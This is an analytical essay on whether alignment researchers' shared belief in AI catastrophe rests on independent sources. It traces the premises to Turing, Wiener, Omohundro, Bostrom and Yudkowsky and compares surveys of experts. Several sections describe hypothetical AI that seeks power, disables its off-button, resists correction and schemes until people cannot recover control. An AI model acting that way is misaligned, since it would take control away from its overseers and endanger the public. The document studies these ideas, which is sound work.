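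When someone posted the opening of Ahmed's paper on LessWrong, it drew three comments. One reader said the introduction was hard to read and didn't make its main point clear. The poster replied that it was somebody else's paper. The other comment was advice on formatting abstracts better. Nobody discussed whether the community was insular. Three comments are too few to prove much, although a community keen to find its own blind spots might have shown more interest.

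### The case for and against working apart

Celia Ford made a similar criticism for a general audience in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer in December 2025. Ford argued that alignment researchers had escaped the slowness of universities by building their own system for training, funding and publishing, but had lost some outside scrutiny as a result. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also the field's largest donor.

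David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Ford that until quite recently most academics saw alignment as very fringe. In 2023 he had listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying for anyone who wants to treat the field's agreement as evidence, because researchers who talk only to colleagues hear only the objections those colleagues think of.

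There are good reasons to avoid journals, however. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is slow given the current pace of AI. Conference reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have used chatbots to do their reviews. Alignment researchers post their papers online before review, as machine learning researchers of all kinds now do.

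One former OpenAI employee told Ford that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything that might look bad. Another said that OpenAI had a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If this is typical, the company teams issued public warnings even though their employers would have preferred a more positive message. That makes the warnings somewhat stronger evidence than the same words from a nonprofit that raises money by warning about AI.

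### What a shared forum does to disagreement

In late 2021 MIRI published a long series of conversations on the forum in which Yudkowsky, Christiano, Ngo, Shah and others argued about how hard alignment would be and how suddenly AI would advance. Their shared vocabulary made it easier to criticise one another's views and get to the point quickly. Readers could follow the argument and add their own objections, which few journals allow.

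The groups remained separate even though they shared a website. In *aog's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, aog describes two influential clusters. One, made up of MIRI, LessWrong and several campaigning organisations, thinks disaster is likely and wants to pause or stop AI development. The other, made up of Anthropic and a group of research nonprofits, concentrates on practical safety techniques for present systems. aog also thinks a close-knit scene can make original work more likely by helping people develop ideas that would look odd to outsiders. Alignment itself may be an example, since hardly any university department would have supported it in 2005.

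The same vocabulary can keep outsiders away. Commenters on *My understanding of what everyone in technical alignment* said academics found the mass of forum posts hard to get into, and forum readers had as much trouble with academic papers. One had heard even AI safety academics call the forums an echo chamber that nobody else read. Another wanted the community to judge research by its technical content, whether or not fear of human extinction motivated the author.

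This barrier matters most for errors that the groups shared. If Christiano made a mistake about supervising AI, a MIRI researcher could quickly point it out. An error in an idea that both had taken from LessWrong would be much more likely to go uncorrected, because the people best placed to notice it would be outsiders who had never learned the jargon.

### How much of the research appears there

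A large part of the field's early work appeared on the forum. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), AI safety still had no conference of its own, although workshops on it had become regular events at large AI conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI.

The best count comes from *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), for which Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 items from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, the site where most machine learning research first appears. The forum supplied three quarters of the combined total. But a forum item could be a short note, while a paper might represent a year's work, so the forum's share of the research effort was smaller. The project's summary on LessWrong, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, describes rapid growth on the forum. An apparent fall in the number of arXiv papers turned out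 to be an error in the data.

*Unintentional AI safety research* reports that about half of the people in a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues called the forum their main place for sharing research, which suggests that it was important but not dominant.

The forum's share has probably fallen since then. Roytburg and Miller's study of twelve conferences found about 2,900 papers from 2020 to 2025 that matched only its safety keywords, although some of their authors may have had no connection with the alignment groups. Safety researchers now also have their own conferences, including the IASEAI meeting where that study appeared.

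In 2026 the field also gained a peer-reviewed journal. Its founders wrote in *An Alignment Journal* that review on the forums is extremely fast but very uneven, and that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert scrutiny. The staff announcement, *The Alignment Journal*, lists Christiano as an adviser. The senior editors include Hadfield-Menell; Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI; and Benjamin Van Roy, who leads a team at Google DeepMind. The staff therefore includes people from all four lineages, as well as some researchers from other fields, such as the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe.

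The journal particularly welcomes negative results, including refutations of published work. But its stated purpose is to help people design a superintelligent AI that shares human values, and for now it is unlikely to review papers on the ethics or social effects of AI. A proof that an alignment method fails would therefore fit there more easily than an argument that the field has exaggerated the danger.

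## Which assumptions the groups shared, and where they came from

The case for catastrophe combines several claims, so anyone arguing that the field exaggerates the danger first has to decide which one to dispute. Each claim also needs its own history, because researchers could have reached one independently of each other and taken another from a single essay.

### The five premises

Most versions of the argument use these premises:

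1. AI may exceed human ability this century. A program that helps a manager run a factory today might later run it better than any manager could.
2. Ability doesn't bring good aims. A chess program that beats every human player still doesn't care whether its opponents enjoy the game.
3. Most aims give a machine reasons to gain power and resist correction. A robot can't fetch coffee after somebody switches it off, so even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to protect its switch.
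4. The loss of control could be permanent. Shareholders can dismiss a dishonest director, but people may have no way to dismiss machines that run the banks and the army.
5. Technical work done early helps. Engineers can design a train's brakes more easily before the train is moving.

The first four premises describe the danger, and the argument in its usual form needs all of them. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If new evidence raised three of them to 95%, the total would rise to 69%, but with the remaining premise at 20% it would be only 17%. The four together can never be more probable than the least probable one. An outsider therefore gains little from four independent opinions that AI will become very capable if all four groups took the claim about power from the same source.

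### What each group claimed

MIRI's clearest early statement of its assumptions is its 2014 research agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They expected AI to surpass people in general reasoning eventually, but gave no date. They thought a superintelligent machine would not share human values by default, and that most goals would give it a reason to take resources people need. They used chess to argue for starting research early. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess, and 47 years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Soares and Fallenstein thought nobody had even the equivalent of Shannon's idealised program for a safe AI.

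Christiano described two kinds of disaster in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the slower one, AI becomes very good at improving whatever people can measure. A police force that uses it to reduce reported crime might suppress complaints and hide its own failures. Companies and governments would go wrong in similar ways, and people would gradually lose the ability to steer society, perhaps without ever agreeing that something had gone wrong.

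The faster disaster starts with training, which tries out many patterns of behaviour and keeps the ones that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He saw reason to worry because many different goals lead to influence-seeking and only a narrow range of goals matches what people intended. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to scheme. On balance he thought it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. Such systems would behave well until something like a war or a cyberattack left people too weak to recover control.

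The slow disaster depends much less on the third premise, since no AI system in it has to seek power at the start. Christiano told a commenter that he had deliberately described fairly ordinary conditions, so that readers could separate objections to the idea that there is any risk from objections to aggravating factors such as very fast progress. Another commenter complained that the description had misled readers, including a journalist at Vox, into thinking that machines would not take control by force. Christiano did expect force to matter, and told Filan in 2021 that, without great care, AI systems would be running most of the important militaries.

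Russell traced the problem to a mistake in how his own field defined success. Gulf News' *Will AI rule the world* quotes his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which calls people intelligent "to the extent that our actions can be expected to achieve our objectives". Researchers had applied the same standard to machines, so a machine could count as very intelligent while pursuing an objective that was bad for everyone. Russell's example was King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved. He also came up with the coffee robot example. He compared permanent loss of control to the situation of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans decide. He thought superintelligent AI might take about eighty years, but argued against waiting, since nobody would postpone work on an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069.

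In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Christiano, Amodei and their four co-authors assumed much less. They wrote that people could usefully discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative. They did suggest penalising a robot for gaining more influence over its surroundings than its task required.

DeepMind's early papers addressed resistance to correction more directly. Orseau and Armstrong warned that a robot might learn to prevent interruptions, for example by disabling its off-button. Leike, Legg and several colleagues built a version of this problem into one of the small computer worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). They began by citing calls for safety research from Bostrom, Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and they listed MIRI's agenda among the first attempts to turn those concerns into technical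 problems.

| Premise | MIRI | Christiano | Russell | Company teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI may exceed people this century | Yes, eventually | About an even chance within 40 years that AI transforms most work | Probably, in about 80 years | DeepMind's founders set out to build it; *Concrete Problems* takes no position |
| Ability doesn't bring good aims | Yes | Yes: training rewards what people can measure | Yes: the Midas problem | Yes, for machines with badly chosen rewards |
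| Most aims favour gaining power | Yes | Plausible, but he didn't know how often | Yes, for machines with fixed objectives | A machine may learn to avoid interruption |
| The loss could be permanent | Yes | Yes, through slow drift or sudden collapse | Yes: the gorilla problem | *Concrete Problems* sets extreme cases aside |
| Early technical work helps | Yes, starting with theory | Yes | Yes, starting with a new definition of AI | Yes, starting with experiments |

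The company column is the weakest support for the case as a whole. *Concrete Problems* does not argue that AI could be catastrophic, so an outsider who counts it as support for that view is misreading it. Some of its six authors did hold the view, but one of them was Christiano, who already has his own column and would be counted twice.

### What they disputed

The disagreement over speed predates three of the four groups' research programmes. In 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in a series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as a book. In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team would find a few deep insights and write a program clever enough to improve itself, and the program would soon be far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected progress to depend more on accumulated knowledge and to spread across many organisations.

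Christiano's view was closer to Hanson's on this point. He expected AI to get better at research gradually, with no crucial threshold at which it could suddenly improve itself. Today's systems partly support that view, since they came from large companies with enormous amounts of computing power. But Christiano has also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* recalled that he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about how soon AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of them had recently spoken to him and reported that he now gave only a 40% chance to slow progress, meaning that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one.

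In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people would have to align the first dangerously powerful system correctly on the first attempt, but he thought they could learn from experiments before then. He also thought Yudkowsky relied too much on MIRI's lack of success. MIRI had looked for a formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, and had not found one. Christiano considered this weak evidence that corrigibility was unworkable, because very few people had tried and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely.

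Christiano was never especially confident that society would respond in time. In 2019 he told Bergal that the evidence did not yet justify confident pessimism, so people who were calm then might still become worried as AI approached human ability. He later put his 2019 confidence that humanity would rise to the challenge at about 50%, and wrote in 2022 that the COVID-19 pandemic had lowered it. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about ordinary politics and hoped instead for a "pivotal act", in which one laboratory would use an aligned AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Christiano thought governments would rightly see such a plan as a threat to their existence.

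The groups sometimes defined success differently, which makes their estimates of the risk of disaster hard to compare. Christiano told Bergal that he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them, and that he did not need to ensure that every future intelligence was aligned.

| Question | MIRI | Christiano | Russell | Company teams |
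|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will the last stage be? | Possibly weeks | Probably years | Hard to predict; several breakthroughs still missing | *Concrete Problems* takes no position |
| Can people align present methods? | Very unlikely | Perhaps, with experiments and many revisions | Not while machines have fixed objectives | Worth trying |
| Will society respond in time? | Probably not | Uncertain, and less hopeful after 2020 | Possibly, if AI researchers change course | *Concrete Problems* takes no position |
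| How likely is disaster? | Almost certain, in Yudkowsky's view by 2022 | Future 10% or 20% worse in expectation (2021) | Serious but avoidable | Legg on extinction soon after human-level AI, in 2011: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |

These are large differences. A person who expects almost certain extinction should probably try to stop AI development altogether, while one who expects a 10% loss might reasonably work at an AI company to reduce it. But Christiano's 2022 essay began with a long list of agreements with Yudkowsky, the first being that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. Almost everyone arguing about speed and difficulty already accepted this.

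### Turing, Wiener and Good

The basic worry is much older than any of the groups. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He credited the idea to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, published in 1872.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, came closer to the modern argument. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes his warning, from a 1960 essay, that as machines improved, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". In the same essay, Wiener wrote that if people could not interfere with a machine once it had started, they had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. He also thought that people's understanding of machines should keep pace with what the machines could do, which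 is close to the fifth premise. Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous draughts-playing program, published a rebuttal the same year, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one, and so on. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He and Turing had worked together breaking German codes during the Second World War, so they may not have reached their similar ideas independently.

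None of the three worked out why a machine with a harmless aim would try to gain power. A much smaller circle of people developed that part of the argument later.

### From Yudkowsky to Bostrom

In 2001, Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length attempt to design an AI with good aims. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016 that others had discussed the risks of AI before MIRI, but thought MIRI had generally written at more length than they had about aligning a machine's values.

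In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote "The Basic AI Drives", the most influential early argument for the third premise. His example was a chess-playing robot. It would play more chess if nobody turned it off and if it had more computers, so unless its designers were careful, it would resist being unplugged and try to acquire resources. It would also resist changes to its goals, because a future version that didn't care about chess would play less of it. The argument assumes only that the machine plans well enough to see what would help, not that it has malice or a survival instinct. Omohundro thanked Yudkowsky and Legg in the acknowledgements for discussing the ideas with him.

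Bostrom gave the second and third premises their standard names. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as survival and more resources. In 2002 he had also defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity or permanently and drastically limit its potential. *Superintelligence* combined these ideas in 2014 and brought them to a wide audience. Its acknowledgements name Yudkowsky, Christiano, Legg, Hassabis and Russell, so people from all four lineages had some contact with the book before it was published.

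This makes it hard to count later citations of Bostrom as independent support. When a DeepMind researcher and a MIRI researcher both cited him, he had already consulted people at both places. Their agreement with the book might show that each had checked its argument, or only that people in their own groups had helped to shape it.

### How Russell, Legg and Christiano came to the problem

Russell has the best claim to having started separately. According to *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, an account of a lecture he gave in Cambridge, his 1994 textbook ended with the question "What if we succeed?" This was six years before Yudkowsky founded MIRI. In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls a 2013 public talk in London in which he ranked the arrival of superintelligent AI as potentially the biggest event in human history. He credits Turing and Wiener with early versions of the warning.

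Russell developed his later thinking with some knowledge of others' work. The 2010 edition of the textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig of Google, discusses Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI and Omohundro's chess robot. It also gives AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a program built to prove a mathematical conjecture that takes over the Earth's resources to make more computers. So Russell could have reached the first two premises by himself but learned the general argument about power from Omohundro.

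Others also influenced MIRI. Russell drafted the January 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI and was the first to sign it, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI* (2018), Yudkowsky said he called the subject "AI alignment" because Russell did. Shared terminology is therefore poor evidence that MIRI was always the source.

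Legg traced his belief that human-level AI was coming to Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read around 2001. The book extrapolated the falling price of computing power, so it gave Legg a reason to accept the first premise that did not depend on Yudkowsky. Legg also worked for the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, according to TIME. Shapira mentions in *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira* that the Singularity Institute sponsored some of Goertzel's early work. Goertzel is still an optimist who strongly disagrees with Yudkowsky, so the people the institute funded and associated with did not always share its opinions.

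Legg certainly knew Yudkowsky's arguments by 2006. That year, before he co-founded DeepMind, he criticized Yudkowsky's remedy on his blog, arguing that nobody could prove a powerful AI to be friendly. In 2011 he told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. The ideas could have reached him through Kurzweil, Goertzel, Omohundro or Yudkowsky, and most likely through several of them.

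Christiano seems to have reached the shared assumptions least independently, as his use of Yudkowsky's vocabulary in 2010 suggests. Nine years later he wrote that none of the concerns in *What failure looks like* was new, and he described the faster disaster as an instance of "optimization daemons", Yudkowsky's term for goal-seeking processes that arise inside a larger system. These borrowings suggest where he met the ideas, and he has been open about the debt, but they don't show that he accepted the ideas on trust. By 2015 he was giving Open Philanthropy advice that few loyal followers of MIRI would have given. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records that he was highly uncertain whether faster AI progress would increase existential risk overall, and that he thought a safety-minded funder would probably reduce the danger even by paying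 for work that sped AI up.

### Garfinkel on deference to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity" treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Soon afterwards, in June 2022, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other clever person who had studied the subject for a long time.

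He offered six examples, which he openly called cherry-picked:

- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and probably cause extinction.
- In 2001 he thought his small team might build an AI beyond human ability by about 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008 he was very confident that AI progress would be sudden, local and cheap in computing power.
- By the early 2010s he gave catastrophe about a 50% chance, although his arguments still had important gaps.
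- In 2016 he relied heavily on "coherence arguments". These start from the fact that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money through a series of trades it willingly accepts, and conclude that a very capable AI will act as if it were maximising some fixed quantity.
- He had not, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken this record into account.

Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, which he called extremely high.

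Richard Ngo, who wrote an introduction to the subject that was on the Alignment Forum's reading list, replied that Garfinkel had asked the wrong question. He argued that people who open up a new field will make more bad predictions than people who wait, because cautious people make few big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and still give great weight to his general picture of the problem. He expected many other alignment researchers to accept Christiano's list of agreements with Yudkowsky, and took the list as a testament to Yudkowsky's record. Their acceptance would support that view if they had each tested the items on the list, but if they learned the items from Yudkowsky, it shows his influence and is weak evidence of his accuracy.

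Rohin Shah objected that exact probabilities matter a lot to people deciding how to spend money. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at about 99.99%. At that figure, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone is useful in only one future out of 10,000, because AI destroys humanity in all the others. If the chance of doom is below 50%, the same work loses less than half its value. Ngo answered that a sensible person would divide resources among several views of the world, so one person's exact figure would matter less. Shah replied that even then, raising the share for Yudkowsky's view from 10% to 20% would be a big change.

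Other critics compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly school essay. In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel rejected the comparison because few young people start an organisation and devote years of work to such a belief. But he conceded that he had not properly defended his main claim about how much to defer, and said he might drop the example about coherence arguments after hearing a more favourable reading of them. He also insisted that being early is different from being reliable, because the first person to take an idea seriously may have been too confident before the evidence arrived.

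Garfinkel's best evidence that deference was common is the reaction to "Death with Dignity". The essay contained no important new argument, yet it alarmed many readers, and he doubted that the same essay by somebody else would have had nearly as much effect. The reaction is evidence about readers in 2022, especially newcomers, but much weaker evidence about Russell, Legg or Christiano, who had all formed their views years earlier and disagreed with Yudkowsky in public.

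In the essay, Garfinkel points out that the early case for catastrophe usually began with a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and that many researchers later stopped finding such a jump likely. He had discussed this and other gaps in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Shah had separately argued that the mathematics of coherence arguments can't show that an AI will seek power, because any behaviour maximises something. People in the field now use those arguments less often.

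The groups examined the arguments for their beliefs and sometimes gave one up, but most researchers who did so kept the conclusion. They may have had other good reasons for it, as Christiano did when he described disasters that don't require a sudden jump. Some may never have based their belief on that argument.

### Which premises had separate origins

The claim that AI may exceed human ability has the most varied origins. Turing, Good and Kurzweil all made it before MIRI existed, and many AI researchers hoped to build such AI from the field's start. An outsider can fairly treat Russell and Yudkowsky as independent sources for the claim, but not for when it might come true.

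The second premise has a weaker and a stronger version. Wiener had stated the weaker one by 1960, that a machine may do exactly what people ask and still not do what they want. Russell built on this, and any programmer can confirm it. The stronger version, that almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, reached the groups mainly through Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The weaker version is enough for most of the argument, so the premise doesn't depend heavily on Yudkowsky and Bostrom's authority.

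The assumption of permanent loss came only partly from Bostrom. Turing and Good imagined machines taking control before he did, but the field learned from his definition of existential risk to treat permanent loss as a separate category. Filan used nearly the same definition when he interviewed Christiano, who answered by estimating how much of humanity's potential AI might destroy.

Wiener also argued for understanding machines before they became too capable, so the fifth premise had an early source outside the groups. MIRI added a full-time research programme. Its founders and Russell agreed that such work was worth doing, but this is only modest evidence that it was, since people who devote their careers to a kind of research nearly always think it useful.

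The claim that most goals favour gaining power comes closest to having a single source. Minsky had a version of it, but the general argument spread mainly through Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who knew one another's work. Russell's textbook cited Omohundro, Legg had talked to him, and Christiano took the name for his version from Yudkowsky. The four groups' agreement on this claim is therefore probably not much stronger evidence than one independent judgement whose reasoning a few capable people had checked.

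Christiano's check was the most useful because he used a different method. Omohundro had asked what an ideal planner would want, whereas Christiano asked which systems a training process would keep, and he found reasons for doubt as well as worry. His answer could have been wrong in ways that Omohundro's was not. But he already knew which conclusion he was testing, and in 2019 no AI system was capable enough to show whether either was right.

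## What the groups believed, compared with outsiders

If all four groups had copied the claim about power from one source without testing it, they would probably have been about equally worried. In 2020 and 2021, people in the field asked its researchers how likely they thought disaster was. Others have asked similar questions of AI researchers and professional forecasters, most of whom had no connection with the groups.

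### Two surveys inside the field

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI, Open Philanthropy or the Future of Humanity Institute, or had recently left OpenAI. Bensinger first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because people had done too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people using them wanted. Forty-four people replied, and their median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second.

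Bensinger published the individual answers without names, but 27 people had said where they worked. The averages for each employer are:

| Affiliation | People | Too little safety research | AI doesn't do what its users want |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| CHAI or Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 19% | 27% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% |
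| Not stated | 16 | 33% | 45% |

The last row leaves out one person who gave only ranges.

MIRI's and OpenAI's estimates of the risk from too little research did not overlap. The lowest estimate at MIRI was 26%, and the highest at OpenAI was 25%. This is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers had not simply adopted MIRI's opinion.

In the survey, MIRI was far more worried than the other groups about AI that doesn't do what its users want. Affiliation accounts for about 61% of the variance in the 27 answers about this. Without MIRI, it accounts for about 11%, which is no more than if employers had been assigned to respondents at random. The survey therefore shows no clear difference among the other groups, and is much weaker evidence that they were independent of one another.

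The samples are also very small. Only two people from CHAI or Berkeley replied, and without the more worried of them, that row would read 10% and 15%. No respondent declared an affiliation with DeepMind, and 17 declared no affiliation. Bensinger acknowledged that some respondents might have given higher answers because they knew he thought the risk was high.

He also tested his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would see more than a 10% chance of permanent, drastic harm from unsolved technical problems. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who best fitted that description (58%) did. Opinions may have changed in the meantime, but he seems to have overestimated how much researchers agreed, despite being at the centre of the field.

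Many respondents warned that their figures were rough. One from CHAI or Berkeley wrote that a few hours' thought or a change of mood could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly quotes a complaint that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Mood could easily explain the difference between 13% and 19%, though probably not the one between 70% at MIRI and 13% at OpenAI.

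In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers how an AI catastrophe would happen, if one did. Seventy-five replied. They divided their probability among five scenarios and a category for anything else:

- A single hostile superintelligence quickly takes over, as in Bostrom's book.
- Training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, as in Christiano's faster disaster.
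- AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, as in Christiano's slower disaster.
- AI makes a war between humans far worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". Despite these similar medians, respondents disagreed widely. Almost two thirds gave at least three of the scenarios no more than 10% each, while every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

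The researchers agreed that AI posed a serious danger but favoured different scenarios, so they can't all have copied one story. They may have noticed real signs of danger, or they may all have learned to expect serious danger from AI.

Bostrom's scenario seemed less likely to 69% of respondents than it had in their first year in the field. Some of them may only have decided that another disaster would come first. But most had become less convinced by the best-known account of the danger and were still working on the problem, which supports Garfinkel's observation that the field had moved away from the idea of sudden jumps in ability. Anyone who had stopped worrying altogether would probably have left the field and so not received the survey.

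Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median was 10%, compared with Bensinger's 30%, even though their question included war and misuse. One reason may be that only one of their respondents gave MIRI as an employer, while five of Bensinger's did. Another may be that their form offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which Bensinger suspected made low answers look normal.

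### What AI researchers in general believed

AI Impacts, the forecasting project once based at MIRI, has asked AI researchers in general how likely extinction is. In October 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before. They gave three versions of a question about extinction to different respondents:

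| What AI might cause | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |

The median estimates were 5% for extinction from AI in general and 10% for extinction from losing control of AI. These are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. People may have given higher answers to the second question because it named a cause, which made the disaster easier to imagine. An outsider should probably treat 5% and 10% as the same rough answer.

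Other questions had the same problem. The respondents estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation instead, they put the date at 2116.

Still, few of these researchers dismissed the danger. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. When Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's argument that a machine may do what people ask for rather than what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they generally did not think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

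The survey's respondents were less convinced that AI would seek power. The survey listed eleven traits that some of the most advanced AI systems might have in 2043, such as finding unexpected ways to reach a goal. The median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. Power-seeking is also the premise for which the four groups had the fewest separate sources.

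Critics objected to the survey's funding and the framing of its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism had supported AI Impacts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that many were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

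Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that her colleagues held a wide range of views and that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against extinction. To reduce bias in who responded, her team described the survey vaguely in its invitations and offered $50 for taking part. The team also looked for signs that worried people had been more likely to answer and found no large effect, although only 15% of the people contacted responded.

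The network influenced the survey's questions more than its answers. The acknowledgements thank Tallinn and Lempel, among others, but most of the thousands of respondents had no known tie to the four groups. Their answers are useful outside evidence about whether the danger seems credible, but they are not a reliable guide to its exact size.

Extinction looks much less prominent when researchers are asked an open question about their worries. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, without suggesting any answers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% named existential risk, 4% named alignment or control, and 10.6% named malicious use. This result doesn't contradict a median of 5%, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about another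 risk.

### Whether outsiders knew the arguments

Outsiders may worry less because they have never studied the case for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics and roughly ten of them safety researchers. Bostrom's version of the claim about power is called "instrumental convergence". Only 21% of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

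People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstated catastrophic risk. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that ignorance of the literature causes some of the scepticism. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

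A small experiment within the survey tested whether ignorance was the main obstacle. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was by Russell, two were other warnings about technology, and the last was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. If ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's text should have made some difference, but five minutes' reading is a very weak treatment. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text.

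The experts' answers about self-preservation were more surprising. Although most of them barely knew the theory, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control without anyone intending it. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
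| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The outsiders almost agreed with the safety researchers about what AI would tend to do, but disagreed much more about whether people could cope with it. This makes the claim about power look less peculiar to the alignment groups than it did in AI Impacts' results. But people who have not read Omohundro or Bostrom may have absorbed the idea from science fiction, which would be another kind of shared source.

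The survey also had ties to the field. A Cambridge fellowship on AI risk funded it and supplied most of the safety researchers, and its definition of artificial general intelligence came from Bensinger. Only about 10% of the people contacted took part.

### Forecasters and the 2023 exchange

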